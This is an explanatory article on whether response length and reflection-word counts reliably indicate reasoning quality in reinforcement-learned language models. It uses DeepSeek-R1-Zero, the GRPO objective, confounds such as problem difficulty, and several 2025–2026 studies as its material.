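# Counting reflection words and response length as proxies for reasoning quality

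## How reasoning models are trained and what the two counts measure

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before giving a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. During training, responses often grow longer, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" become more common. Both trends accompanied rising accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and researchers have since used both as convenient proxies for reasoning quality. Counting tokens and words takes a few lines of code, whereas checking whether a page of algebra is valid takes an expert or another model. How reliable the proxies are depends on how the training works and what the counts measure.

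### From base model to reasoning model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. To write a response, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Generation stops when the model writes a special end token or reaches its token limit. A response cut off by the limit may contain no answer.

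A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a maths question, it may answer, or it may continue with other text that often follows such questions on web pages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 competition problems and used another model to judge whether each response was an answer, right or wrong. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time without any special prompt. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, answered least often until the researchers wrapped the question in a template that asked for reasoning and then an answer. They suspect that Qwen's training text already contained questions joined to their solutions. "Base model" therefore refers to a stage of training, and a model at that stage may already have habits that are later credited to reinforcement learning.

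A developer can turn a base model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The developer collects traces from another, usually stronger, model and trains the base model to reproduce them token by token. The base model learns the wording as well as the method, so if the traces are full of "wait", it will probably write "wait" too.

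Reinforcement learning gives the model no text to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successor, describes rewarding maths responses by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming responses by running the code on test cases. Responses that put the working inside designated tags received a further reward of equal weight. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek applied this training directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, a set-up known as zero-RL. This scheme does not directly reward length or the word "wait". Either can become more common because it helps the model reach correct answers, or merely because it happened to appear in responses that scored well.

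During a training run, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. A curve of "length during training" plots the length of responses, either from these checkpoints or from the model as it trains.

### How GRPO scores an answer

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model writes a group of responses: 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where a training step covered 32 questions and hence 512 responses. Each response *i* in a group of size *G* receives a reward *r*, and its advantage is

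A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 responses out of 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26. A rare success thus counts for more than a common one. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every response equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. The standard deviation is then zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by it.

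Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a "wait" that introduces a real correction and one that introduces a pointless second look both become more probable if the final answer is right and less probable if it is wrong. The advantage contains no term for length. Length enters in the loss that converts advantages into changes to the model, and Liu and colleagues found a bias there that can lengthen wrong answers.

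### Word count and word rate

Response length is the number of tokens in a response. This definition works within one model, but models split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have more tokens in one model than in another. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) therefore measured length in characters in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, which compares ten models.

Counting reflection words requires a list of them, and papers use different lists. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) used 15 entries, including "wait", "verify", "re-check", "try again" and "yet", and counted them at each training step. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) compared the most frequent reflection words in three models. "Wait", "but", "maybe" and "hmm" made the list for all three, while "hold on" and "verify" made it only for the Qwen model and "however" only for the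 other two. The paper uses this overlap to justify one fixed list. A fixed list is less reliable for ranking models against each other, because a model can score low simply by preferring a synonym that isn't on it. The count also includes ordinary uses of words like "but" and "yet" that don't signal reconsideration.

Given a list, there are two ways to report the result. The word count is the number of occurrences per response or per batch of responses. The word rate is the number per 1,000 tokens, the measure that Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used to follow "wait" across training stages. An invented run shows how far apart they can drift:

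| Checkpoint | Response length | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | "Wait" per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,000 | 4 | 8 |
| Late, same rate | 10,000 | 4 | 40 |
| Late, half the rate | 10,000 | 2 | 20 |

If responses become five times as long and the rate of "wait" stays constant, the count also rises fivefold, from 8 to 40, even though the model is no more likely to write "wait" at any given point. In the last row, the rate has halved, but the count is still two and a half times its starting value. When length also grows during a run, a graph of the counts therefore largely reflects the growth in length.

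Some studies report the share of responses that contain at least one reflection word, but this share also tends to rise with response length. If a rare word occurs independently at a constant rate of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, about 18% of 2,000-token responses would contain it, compared with 63% of 10,000-token responses. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* computes the share separately for correct and incorrect responses. This improves on a simple count because it takes accuracy into account, but it doesn't remove the effect of length.

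### Three comparisons

People can use a proxy for reasoning quality in three ways. They can compare checkpoints from a training run to see whether the later ones, which write longer responses, reason better than the earlier ones. They can compare models to see whether the one that writes more, or expresses more doubt, reasons better. And they can compare several answers from one model to the same question to decide which to believe.

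Evidence for one of these uses is weak evidence for the others, as an invented example shows. An early checkpoint gets 40% of questions right and averages 2,000 tokens, with 1,700 for its correct answers and 2,200 for its wrong ones. A later checkpoint gets 70% right and averages 8,000 tokens, with 7,400 for correct answers and 9,400 for wrong ones. Length and accuracy rise together over training, even though correct answers are shorter on average at each checkpoint. A reader who concluded from the training curve that longer answers are better would tend to pick the wrong one when comparing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same checkpoint.

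The second half of that pattern is common in real models. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took 150 maths problems and drew ten responses to each from two small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On problems that received both right and wrong responses, the wrong responses were longer than the right responses to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger.

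The comparisons differ in how much they hold fixed. Several answers from one model to one question, generated with the same settings, differ only through random sampling. Two checkpoints share an origin but differ in everything that training changed between them, including arithmetic skill, formatting and phrasing, and length may have changed along with any of these. Two models from different companies may share almost nothing, and even their typical response lengths differ. When *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on a trivia benchmark, the distribution of trace lengths had a second peak that came purely from differences between the models. To account for such differences, Feng and colleagues first estimated every correlation within a single model, then looked for patterns that recurred across models.

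### Difficulty, token limits and temperature

Problem difficulty is the most common confound. Hard problems take longer to work through, and models get them wrong more often, so long answers are wrong more often even if length does no harm. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, always in 1,000 tokens, and is right nine times. It answers a hard question ten times, always in 6,000 tokens, and is right twice. Across all twenty answers, the eleven correct ones average about 1,900 tokens and the nine wrong ones about 5,400. Yet length doesn't predict correctness within either question, because all ten answers to each question are the same length.

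This confound is large in real data. Across the 339 exam questions in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), output length alone accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. The confound can also hide a relationship or reverse its sign. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analysed how long people spent on visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones by 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a quarter. Across puzzles, the relationship was reversed, at −0.54, because people solved the easy ones quickly. The two effects nearly cancelled when the data were pooled. For language models on the same puzzles, Wang found longer traces on failed attempts even after controlling for the puzzle. But the data included only one answer per model for each puzzle, so this result compares different models on the same puzzle and cannot show which of one model's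 answers to trust.

The usual remedy is to sample many answers to each question and compare each answer with the average for that question. Feng and colleagues drew 16 traces per question, subtracted the question's mean from both length and correctness, and correlated the results. Questions that a model always or never solves drop out because correctness doesn't vary, so the findings apply to questions of middling difficulty. This restriction has some justification, since *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy barely varied with length on easy questions and stayed low at every length on the hardest. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the typical length of a correct answer and was lower for shorter and longer answers, a pattern that a single correlation coefficient cannot represent.

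Difficulty can also affect results through the mix of examples. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a classifier read a model's internal state partway through a trace and predicted whether the answer would be right. Its performance seemed to decline at later points in the trace, but the short traces had ended by then, leaving 566 of the original 1,500 examples. Within each level of difficulty, the classifier did about equally well throughout.

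Token limits also distort the relationship between length and accuracy, because a response that hits the limit before reaching its answer is scored as wrong and is among the longest in the sample. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Longer responses were also more often wrong among those that finished well short of the limit, so truncation explains only part of the pattern in their data. Changing the limit during training can affect both length and accuracy. DeepSeek doubled it at step 8,200 of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, and both jumped at that step.

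Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its next token. At low temperature the model nearly always writes the most probable token, and at high temperature it writes less probable ones more often. Temperature changed accuracy by up to 15% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and it can change word rates far more. Kou and colleagues compared the base and final checkpoints of a zero-RL run on OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0, and from 5.1 to 76.5 at temperature 0.6. For the same training run, the rate therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 or 15, depending on a setting chosen after training. At the lower temperature, 29% of the final checkpoint's responses also reached the length limit. Kou and colleagues so compare rates only within a series measured at fixed settings.

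### AUROC

Studies that use length or word counts to identify correct answers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose the signal is brevity, and a model gives three correct answers of 900, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 2,000 and 6,000. The correct answer is shorter in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the analyst had assumed that longer is better, the AUROC would have been 0.17. For this reason, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fixed the direction of every signal in advance, noting that the wrong choice turns 0.72 into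 0.28.

Any confound in the pooled answers affects the AUROC. In the example of the easy and the hard question, brevity scores 0.85 over all twenty answers and exactly 0.5 within each question. Brevity would help someone decide which answers in a mixed batch to check, since those to hard questions need checking, but it would not help in choosing among the ten answers to the hard question. A high AUROC for a word count also does not show that the information comes from the words. In Althoubi's data, a count of hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" reached 0.815, but dividing the count by response length lowered the AUROC to 0.611.

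## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: length, reflection words and accuracy rise together

The habit of treating longer answers and more reflection words as signs of better reasoning comes largely from one training run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million attempts at problems with checkable answers. The company reports that the run took roughly 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which would cost about $202,000 to rent. Outside researchers have mostly studied the finished model or tried the recipe on much smaller ones, so knowledge of the run itself comes mainly from DeepSeek's own plots.

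### The two curves and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek tracked accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, averaging over 16 responses to each question. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, or to 77.9% according to a Nature Asia press release about the later journal version. DeepSeek also tracked accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. On levels 1 to 3, the model quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5, the hardest.

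Meanwhile, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek measured length on the training questions, so the accuracy and length curves come from different problems. Accuracy on the easier MATH problems stopped rising early, while average length kept increasing. The researchers didn't split length by difficulty, so it's unclear from the average whether the extra tokens went into hard problems that needed them or whether responses to easy problems grew as well, with no accuracy left to gain.

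DeepSeek's researchers interpreted the rising length curve as the model learning to think longer about problems, and called the growth an "intrinsic development within the model". They wrote that reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches arose spontaneously as responses lengthened, and significantly improved the model's reasoning. The claim that the growth was intrinsic has some support, since the reward did not include length, although DeepSeek did double the token limit at step 8,200. The claim that reflection and exploration improved reasoning is causal, and two rising curves are not enough to establish it. Better arithmetic, formatting or choice of method could also have raised accuracy over the same 10,400 steps. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek had not tested whether longer reasoning leads to better answers,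 either for R1-Zero or for its successor R1.

The best-known evidence for spontaneous reflection is a single reasoning trace. An intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1-Zero was looking for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, arrived at a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it returned to the original equation and began by squaring both sides again. The trace shows a model interrupting itself without having been fine-tuned to do so. DeepSeek printed it only up to about the restart, so readers can't tell whether starting over led to a correct answer.

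### Ten words and the timing of "wait"

To track reflection, DeepSeek asked three experts to each suggest several reflective words, then merged the suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". During training, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long reasoning.

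The DeepSeek-R1 paper plots the frequency of "wait" separately. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The paper infers from this that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

DeepSeek did not divide the counts by response length, so the five- to sevenfold rise includes whatever increase longer responses alone would have produced. The counts also include words used for other purposes, such as "evaluate" in "evaluate the integral", "error" in "the error term", and ordinary uses of "but" and "however". DeepSeek does not describe checking how many of the counted words marked real reconsideration. A single change of mind can also be counted more than once, as with "Wait, wait. Wait." in the aha trace, which adds three to the count.

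The separate plot for "wait" is more informative than the ten-word total. Length alone is unlikely to explain the spikes, because a word that is nearly absent stays rare even in responses several times as long. The model's wording did change, but late in training. DeepSeek describes AIME accuracy as improving steadily throughout training, and accuracy on the easier MATH levels had levelled off early, so much of the improvement took place while the model hardly ever wrote "wait". Other kinds of reflection may have contributed to that improvement, since the ten-word total rose gradually from the start.

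The spikes also occur close to when the token limit was doubled. A higher limit leaves more room for "wait" in each response, and a few very long responses that get stuck repeating the word could raise the total for a whole batch. A plot of total occurrences looks the same whether many responses contain one "wait" or a few contain dozens. Plotting the share of responses with at least one "wait" alongside the rate per 1,000 tokens would have helped to distinguish these cases.

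If "wait" started near zero and then rose sharply, the other nine words combined must have grown by a smaller factor than the total. For example, if the total had gone from 100 to 600 and "wait" from 1 to 150, the other nine would have gone from 99 to 450, which is about 4.5-fold rather than sixfold.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several projects had reproduced its training on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, according to *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a February 2025 blog post by Liu, Chen and colleagues. All the projects reported an aha moment, typically along with longer responses. The post raised the possibility that the base models in these replications already wrote self-reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning.

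That objection applied to the small replications, many of which used Qwen2.5 models. It didn't cover DeepSeek's own run, because nobody in this debate had examined DeepSeek-V3-Base. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues hosted that model themselves and gave it 500 MATH questions in DeepSeek's prompt template. They ran similar tests on other base models, choosing a template to suit each. Every model wrote eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, or 40,000 responses per model.

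Liu and colleagues then had to decide what counts as reflection. They left out "wait" and "try again" because base models often wander off topic or write nonsense, and both phrases frequently appear in such text when nothing is being reconsidered. Their pool had 15 entries. Ten were words beginning with "re", such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "re-evaluate", some of them in two spellings. The other five were "go over the steps", "double-check", "verify again", "think again" and "check again". None of DeepSeek's ten words is in this pool. The nearest matches are pairs like "check" and "check again", where the longer phrase is much stricter. The two teams' counts of "reflection" therefore can't be compared directly.

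Different model families also tended to use different phrases. "Check again", "double-check" and "recheck" were among the phrases the Qwen2.5 models used most, while Llama models often wrote "think again". DeepSeek's models never used "re-evaluate", "re-examine" or "verify again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in training text explain this. A keyword pool that includes "re-evaluate" and "re-examine" therefore favours Qwen models over DeepSeek's.

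Even the strict pool produced false matches. One question asked for the lowest positive number that is divisible by 23 and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 89. The model proposed to try values of a variable *k* in turn and, if one failed, to increase *k* and "check again". The phrase matched the pool, but it described the next step of a planned search rather than doubt about anything the model had written.

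To catch such cases, and to find reflection that uses none of the listed phrases, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify each response. GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled one response as self-reflection. The question asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The response started from 496, the largest multiple of 4 below 500, rejected it because it is not divisible by 3, and moved on to 492, which works. This was again only a search through candidates in order. The keyword method would have filtered the response out because it contained none of the 15 phrases.

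Liu and colleagues therefore cross-checked the two methods against each other. This removes many false positives, but if a response must pass both tests, it also excludes reflection that uses none of the listed phrases, which GPT-4o-mini was meant to detect. They also reported results per question, counting a question as reflective if at least one of its eight responses was. This measure can be high even when reflection is rare. If each response had a 5% chance of containing reflection, about a third of the questions would still count as reflective. The measure is suited to showing that a model can reflect, but it is a poor guide to how often the model does so.

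DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what Liu and colleagues call "a decent amount" of self-reflection without any reinforcement learning, as did nearly all the other base models. One response, on counting the elements in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, broke off with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Another wrote "Aha!" on spotting a trigonometric identity. The strict pool deliberately omits "wait" and "try again", so it doesn't count either phrase in the Pascal response.

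The starting model already produced reflection occasionally, so the rise in DeepSeek's curve could reflect training making an existing habit more common. Liu and colleagues did find reflection more often in R1-Zero than in the base model. Its presence in the base model is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, because a phrase can be rare in a batch of 512 responses and still appear somewhere among 40,000. Later work has traced the habit to base models' training data.

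### Eightfold growth in length

Liu and colleagues also compared the length, in characters, of responses from the base model and the finished R1-Zero on the 500 MATH questions. They sorted the responses by outcome and left out truncated ones, which hit the token limit. "Unformatted" responses lack the required answer format.

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
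| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Unformatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

The trained model is far more accurate than the base model and writes far longer responses, but in both models incorrect responses are, on average, about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. Liu and colleagues attribute that gap to question difficulty, though the bias they found in the GRPO loss may also have contributed in R1-Zero.

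Difficulty may also exaggerate the growth in length. R1-Zero solved most of the questions that the base model got wrong, so its correct responses include more answers to hard questions, which run long. Its incorrect responses come mainly from questions that were still too hard. Average length could therefore rise somewhat in both groups even if responses to any given question stayed the same length. Excluding truncated responses, which are the longest, would understate the growth if R1-Zero produced more of them. Comparing lengths question by question would have shown how much of the eightfold growth is real lengthening, though the change in the mix of questions seems unlikely to account for most of it.

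If response length grew eightfold and DeepSeek's count of the ten reflection words grew only five- to sevenfold, then the rate of reflection words per unit of length would have fallen to between 63% and 88% of its starting value, even though the count rose.

The calculation is only a warning, however, because the two figures come from different data. DeepSeek counted words during training, while Liu and colleagues measured characters in responses to 500 MATH questions, from the untrained and finished models only. Training problems may be harder than MATH, and responses to them may have grown by more or less than eight times. DeepSeek's text describes the growth only as "hundreds to thousands of reasoning tokens", which fits a wide range of factors. The comparison does establish that the growth in length is large enough to account for the whole rise in the ten-word total. Arguing that R1-Zero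 became more inclined to reflect at a given point in its reasoning therefore requires other evidence, such as the late appearance of "wait".

### One hundred answers to the same question

Liu and colleagues then tested whether R1-Zero's answers are more accurate when they contain self-reflection. They took the questions on which at least one of eight responses from R1-Zero had shown self-reflection. For each question, they sampled 100 responses and subtracted the accuracy of those without self-reflection from the accuracy of those with it. Comparing responses to the same question prevents differences in difficulty between questions from affecting the result.

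For nearly half the questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate than answers without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-reflection does not necessarily imply higher accuracy when the finished model answers questions. The data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

If reflection made no difference, the reflective answers would be more accurate by chance on about half of the questions, or slightly fewer because ties count as "no more accurate". The observed share was a little over half, which fits either no effect or a small benefit. The size of the differences also matters, but it is hard to judge when the groups are small. If 10 of the 100 answers to a question contain reflection and the model is right 80% of the time either way, the two groups' accuracy would still typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance.

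R1-Zero is also very good at MATH, scoring 95.9% on a standard set of 500 of the benchmark's problems, according to DeepSeek. When the model answers a question correctly nearly every time, with or without reflection, reflection has little room to help, and the question is counted as one where it didn't. AIME problems, which the model often fails, would have been a more demanding test.

Detection errors can also make the two groups look more alike than they are. If Liu and colleagues sorted these answers with the same strict pool, a response that said "wait, that's wrong" and then fixed the mistake could have been placed in the group without reflection.

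A deeper difficulty is that reflection wasn't randomly assigned. Even on a single question, a model may reconsider mainly in attempts that have already gone wrong. Reflection could then correct some of those attempts and still appear no better than average, much as people who see a doctor are less healthy than people who don't. Isolating its effect would require changing the traces by adding or preventing reflection.

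Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection may have been useful during training, even if it does little in the finished model, because it could help the model explore. This is plausible under GRPO, where a hard question provides no training signal unless at least one response succeeds. A model that sometimes drops a failing approach and tries another is more likely to produce that success, and training then reinforces whatever method worked. By the end of the run, the model may use the right method immediately and no longer need to switch. The test on finished answers can't detect this benefit, which Liu and colleagues left outside the scope of their analysis.

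The traces of R1, R1-Zero's successor, suggest why a "wait" so often fails to help. Marjanović and colleagues divided R1's traces into stages: the model defines the problem, works out a first answer, reconsiders it in a number of "reconstruction" cycles, and then commits to an answer. "Wait" and "alternatively" typically open a reconstruction. The researchers developed this scheme by reading traces and, to validate it, had GPT-4o apply it to 400 traces from four kinds of task and inspected the annotations. In some reconstructions, especially early ones, the model tried a new approach and followed it to the end. In many others, it went back over an idea it had already checked, which the researchers called rumination.

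In one of their examples, a primary-school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 found the total of 3, then repeatedly questioned what "half that much" might refer to, reaching 3 each time. A harder problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them insist on sitting together. R1 first obtained the correct answer, 720, then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, and about twenty cycles in, it was considering 480. Both traces would score high on a count of reflection words, although the reflection added nothing in the first problem and led R1 to doubt a correct answer in the second.

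DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, but not R1-Zero, on curated traces before and between rounds of reinforcement learning, and Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-sounding patterns may owe a good deal to that curation. Their examples show what can follow a "wait" in R1's output, but not how often R1-Zero's reflections accomplished nothing.

### The count becomes a yardstick

The two measures became a test of success despite these doubts. *VisualThinker* tried to repeat R1-Zero's training on a model that takes images as well as text. Its abstract describes self-reflection and growing responses as the "key characteristics" that earlier attempts had failed to reproduce, and reports the first successful replication of them, on a model with 2 billion parameters. The model also reached 59.47% on a benchmark of visual questions. By the abstract's standard, a run that raised accuracy with short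 answers and no self-reflection would have counted as a failed replication.

*Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* took a more cautious approach to the same kind of model. Its 15-word list brings back "wait" and "try again", which Liu and colleagues had rejected, and shares nine entries with their pool. The researchers introduced the word count as a direct measure of reflective reasoning, but argued that frequency alone is insufficient and added five ratios:

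- the share of all responses that contain a reflection word
- the share of correct responses that contain one
- the share of incorrect responses that contain one
- the accuracy of responses with a reflection word
- the accuracy of responses without one

In an invented batch of 100 responses, 20 contain a reflection word, and 5 of those are correct. Of the other 80, 48 are correct. Reflection words therefore appear in 20% of all responses, 9% of correct ones and 32% of incorrect ones. Accuracy is 25% with a reflection word and 60% without. A bare count would have shown only the 20% figure, or that it was rising. The ratios still pool different questions, so the accuracy gap might mean only that the model uses reflection words on the hard ones.

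The researchers computed these ratios while training two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of visual maths problems, repeating each of the four experiments three times. In all four, the share of responses with reflection words rose and fell with response length. Accuracy often did not follow either measure, so anyone judging the runs by length or reflection words would have misjudged several of them. In two experiments, responses became shorter while accuracy improved. In another, the share with reflection words went up, but the accuracy of those responses stayed between 20% and 30%. Reflective responses remained a minority throughout, and most of the gain in accuracy came from responses without reflection words. Length also depended on the random seed, and repeated runs of the same experiment diverged late in training. All of these results come from responses limited to 2,048 tokens,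 which is low by the standards of R1-Zero and left little room for long chains of reconsideration.

By 2026, researchers were citing counts of reflection words to support opposite conclusions. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach models to recover from their own errors. They collected failed traces, cut each one off halfway, and had the model continue it several times. They then fine-tuned the model on the continuations that reached the right answer. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of traces that had been correct from the start.

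The 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 after the recovery training and 54.3% after the baseline training, each with 6,000 traces. On AIME 2025 it scored 37.5% and 34.7%. To find out whether the gains came from real self-correction, Chen and colleagues counted phrases in responses to AIME 2024 from models trained on 8,000 traces instead of 6,000. The recovery model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for the baseline. They took this as a sign that the model can monitor its reasoning and recover from errors.

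These are raw counts, not adjusted for response length. A simpler explanation for them is that the model learned the phrases from its training text. The recovery traces pick up in the middle of failed attempts, so that text probably contains many admissions of error, and fine-tuning on it teaches the phrases whether or not it teaches the model to recover from errors. The result also depends on which phrases are counted. Both models wrote "let me verify" and "let me double-check" at similarly high frequencies, so a list built around those would have found little difference. The evidence would be more persuasive if responses containing "I was wrong" ended in correct answers more often for the recovery model than for the baseline. The accuracy scores, which don't depend on the word counts, modestly favour the method.

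Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, interpret a drop in reflection words as an improvement. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on solutions that set out the physical situation before calculating. Before this training, 309 of 500 sampled responses (61.8%) contained expressions such as "wait", "rethink" or "verify". Afterwards, only 5 of 500 (1.0%) did on the same questions. They interpret this to mean that the original model used tokens to revisit and correct earlier steps, while the fine-tuned model tended to formulate the problem correctly from the start.

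Shorter responses can't explain a drop of that size. If reflection words had kept appearing at the same rate, responses would have had to become nearly 100 times shorter to bring the share down to 1%. The model had stopped using these words, as expected after fine-tuning on structured solutions that presumably contain few of them. Its average accuracy on three physics benchmarks barely changed, from 40.8% to 40.5%, with individual scores going from 51.8% to 50.3%, from 43.2% to 41.5% and from 27.3% to 29.8%. The fine-tuned model did better than the original with a limit of about 1,000 tokens but worse with a limit of 512, and the original caught up at higher limits. Zhang and colleagues say the link between the change in reflection and the saving in tokens needs further investigation.

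Both teams could be right about their own models. One model may have become better at recovering from mistakes, while the other may have started making fewer. If so, reflection words describe how a model works through a problem, but a rise or fall in their number doesn't by itself show whether the model is doing so better or worse. Each team also had accuracy results to help it decide which direction counted as an improvement.

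## How the GRPO loss can lengthen wrong answers

DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero did not include length, but the GRPO loss, which turns rewards into changes to the model, divides each answer's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues pointed out that longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's response length may come from this division rather than from better reasoning.

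### The objective

For each question, GRPO adjusts the model to maximise

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t min( ρ_i,t · A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )

The loss is the same expression with its sign reversed. The first sum runs over the *G* responses in the group and the second over the tokens of each response. *L_i* is the number of tokens in response *i*, and *A_i* is the response's advantage, which is the same for all of its tokens.

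The ratio ρ is the probability the current model gives a token divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1. Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses, and the ratio drifts from 1 as those updates change the model.

The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a correct response stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a wrong response stops once its ratio drops below 0.8. The original objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Liu and colleagues left this penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also leaves it out, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

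GRPO averages first over the tokens in each response, using the factor 1/L_i, and then over the responses, using 1/G. Responses with the same advantage therefore have the same total influence, whatever their length.

### Four answers to one question

At the first update every ratio is 1, so the weight on each token is A_i / L_i, apart from the factor 1/G that all tokens share. Suppose a model writes two correct answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 200 and 1,000 tokens. Half the answers are correct, so the advantage is +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Each token then gets a weight of +0.01 in the short correct answer, +0.0025 in the long correct answer, −0.005 in the short wrong answer, and −0.001 in the long wrong answer.

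Training therefore reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token than long ones. It also penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long, so a model that can't yet solve a question gets a smaller per-token penalty if it writes a longer answer.

The same arithmetic applies to reflection words. If "wait" appears once in the 400-token correct answer and once in the 1,000-token wrong one, the two weights add up to +0.0015. On balance, training raises the word's probability, even though it appeared equally often in right and wrong answers.

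The effect of dividing by length depends on how many answers in the group are correct. Suppose the 200-token answer had also been right, leaving only the 1,000-token answer wrong. The advantages become +0.58 for each of the three correct answers and −1.73 for the wrong one. The per-token weights are +0.0058, +0.0029 and +0.0014 for the correct answers, from shortest to longest, and −0.0017 for the wrong one. Because there is no other wrong answer to compare it with, the division only ranks the correct answers, with the shortest first. If one answer were correct and three were wrong, the division would only rank the wrong ones, with the longest first.

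Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, observed a pattern that fits this account. They sorted geometry problems by how often a model that handles images and text solved them in eight attempts, then trained the model on either the easy or the hard ones. Training on hard problems made responses much longer but barely improved accuracy, while training on easy problems shortened responses and improved accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the division by response length, but hard geometry problems may also need longer solutions. Repeating the runs without the division would have shown how much each contributes.

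The same study added rewards that directly favored longer or shorter correct answers. Length changed a great deal in both directions, but accuracy changed little.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues derived the objective from the goal of raising the expected reward. The standard gradient for that goal multiplies a response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. That log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so each token gets the full reward. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Neither response length nor the standard deviation of the group's rewards appears in the derivation.

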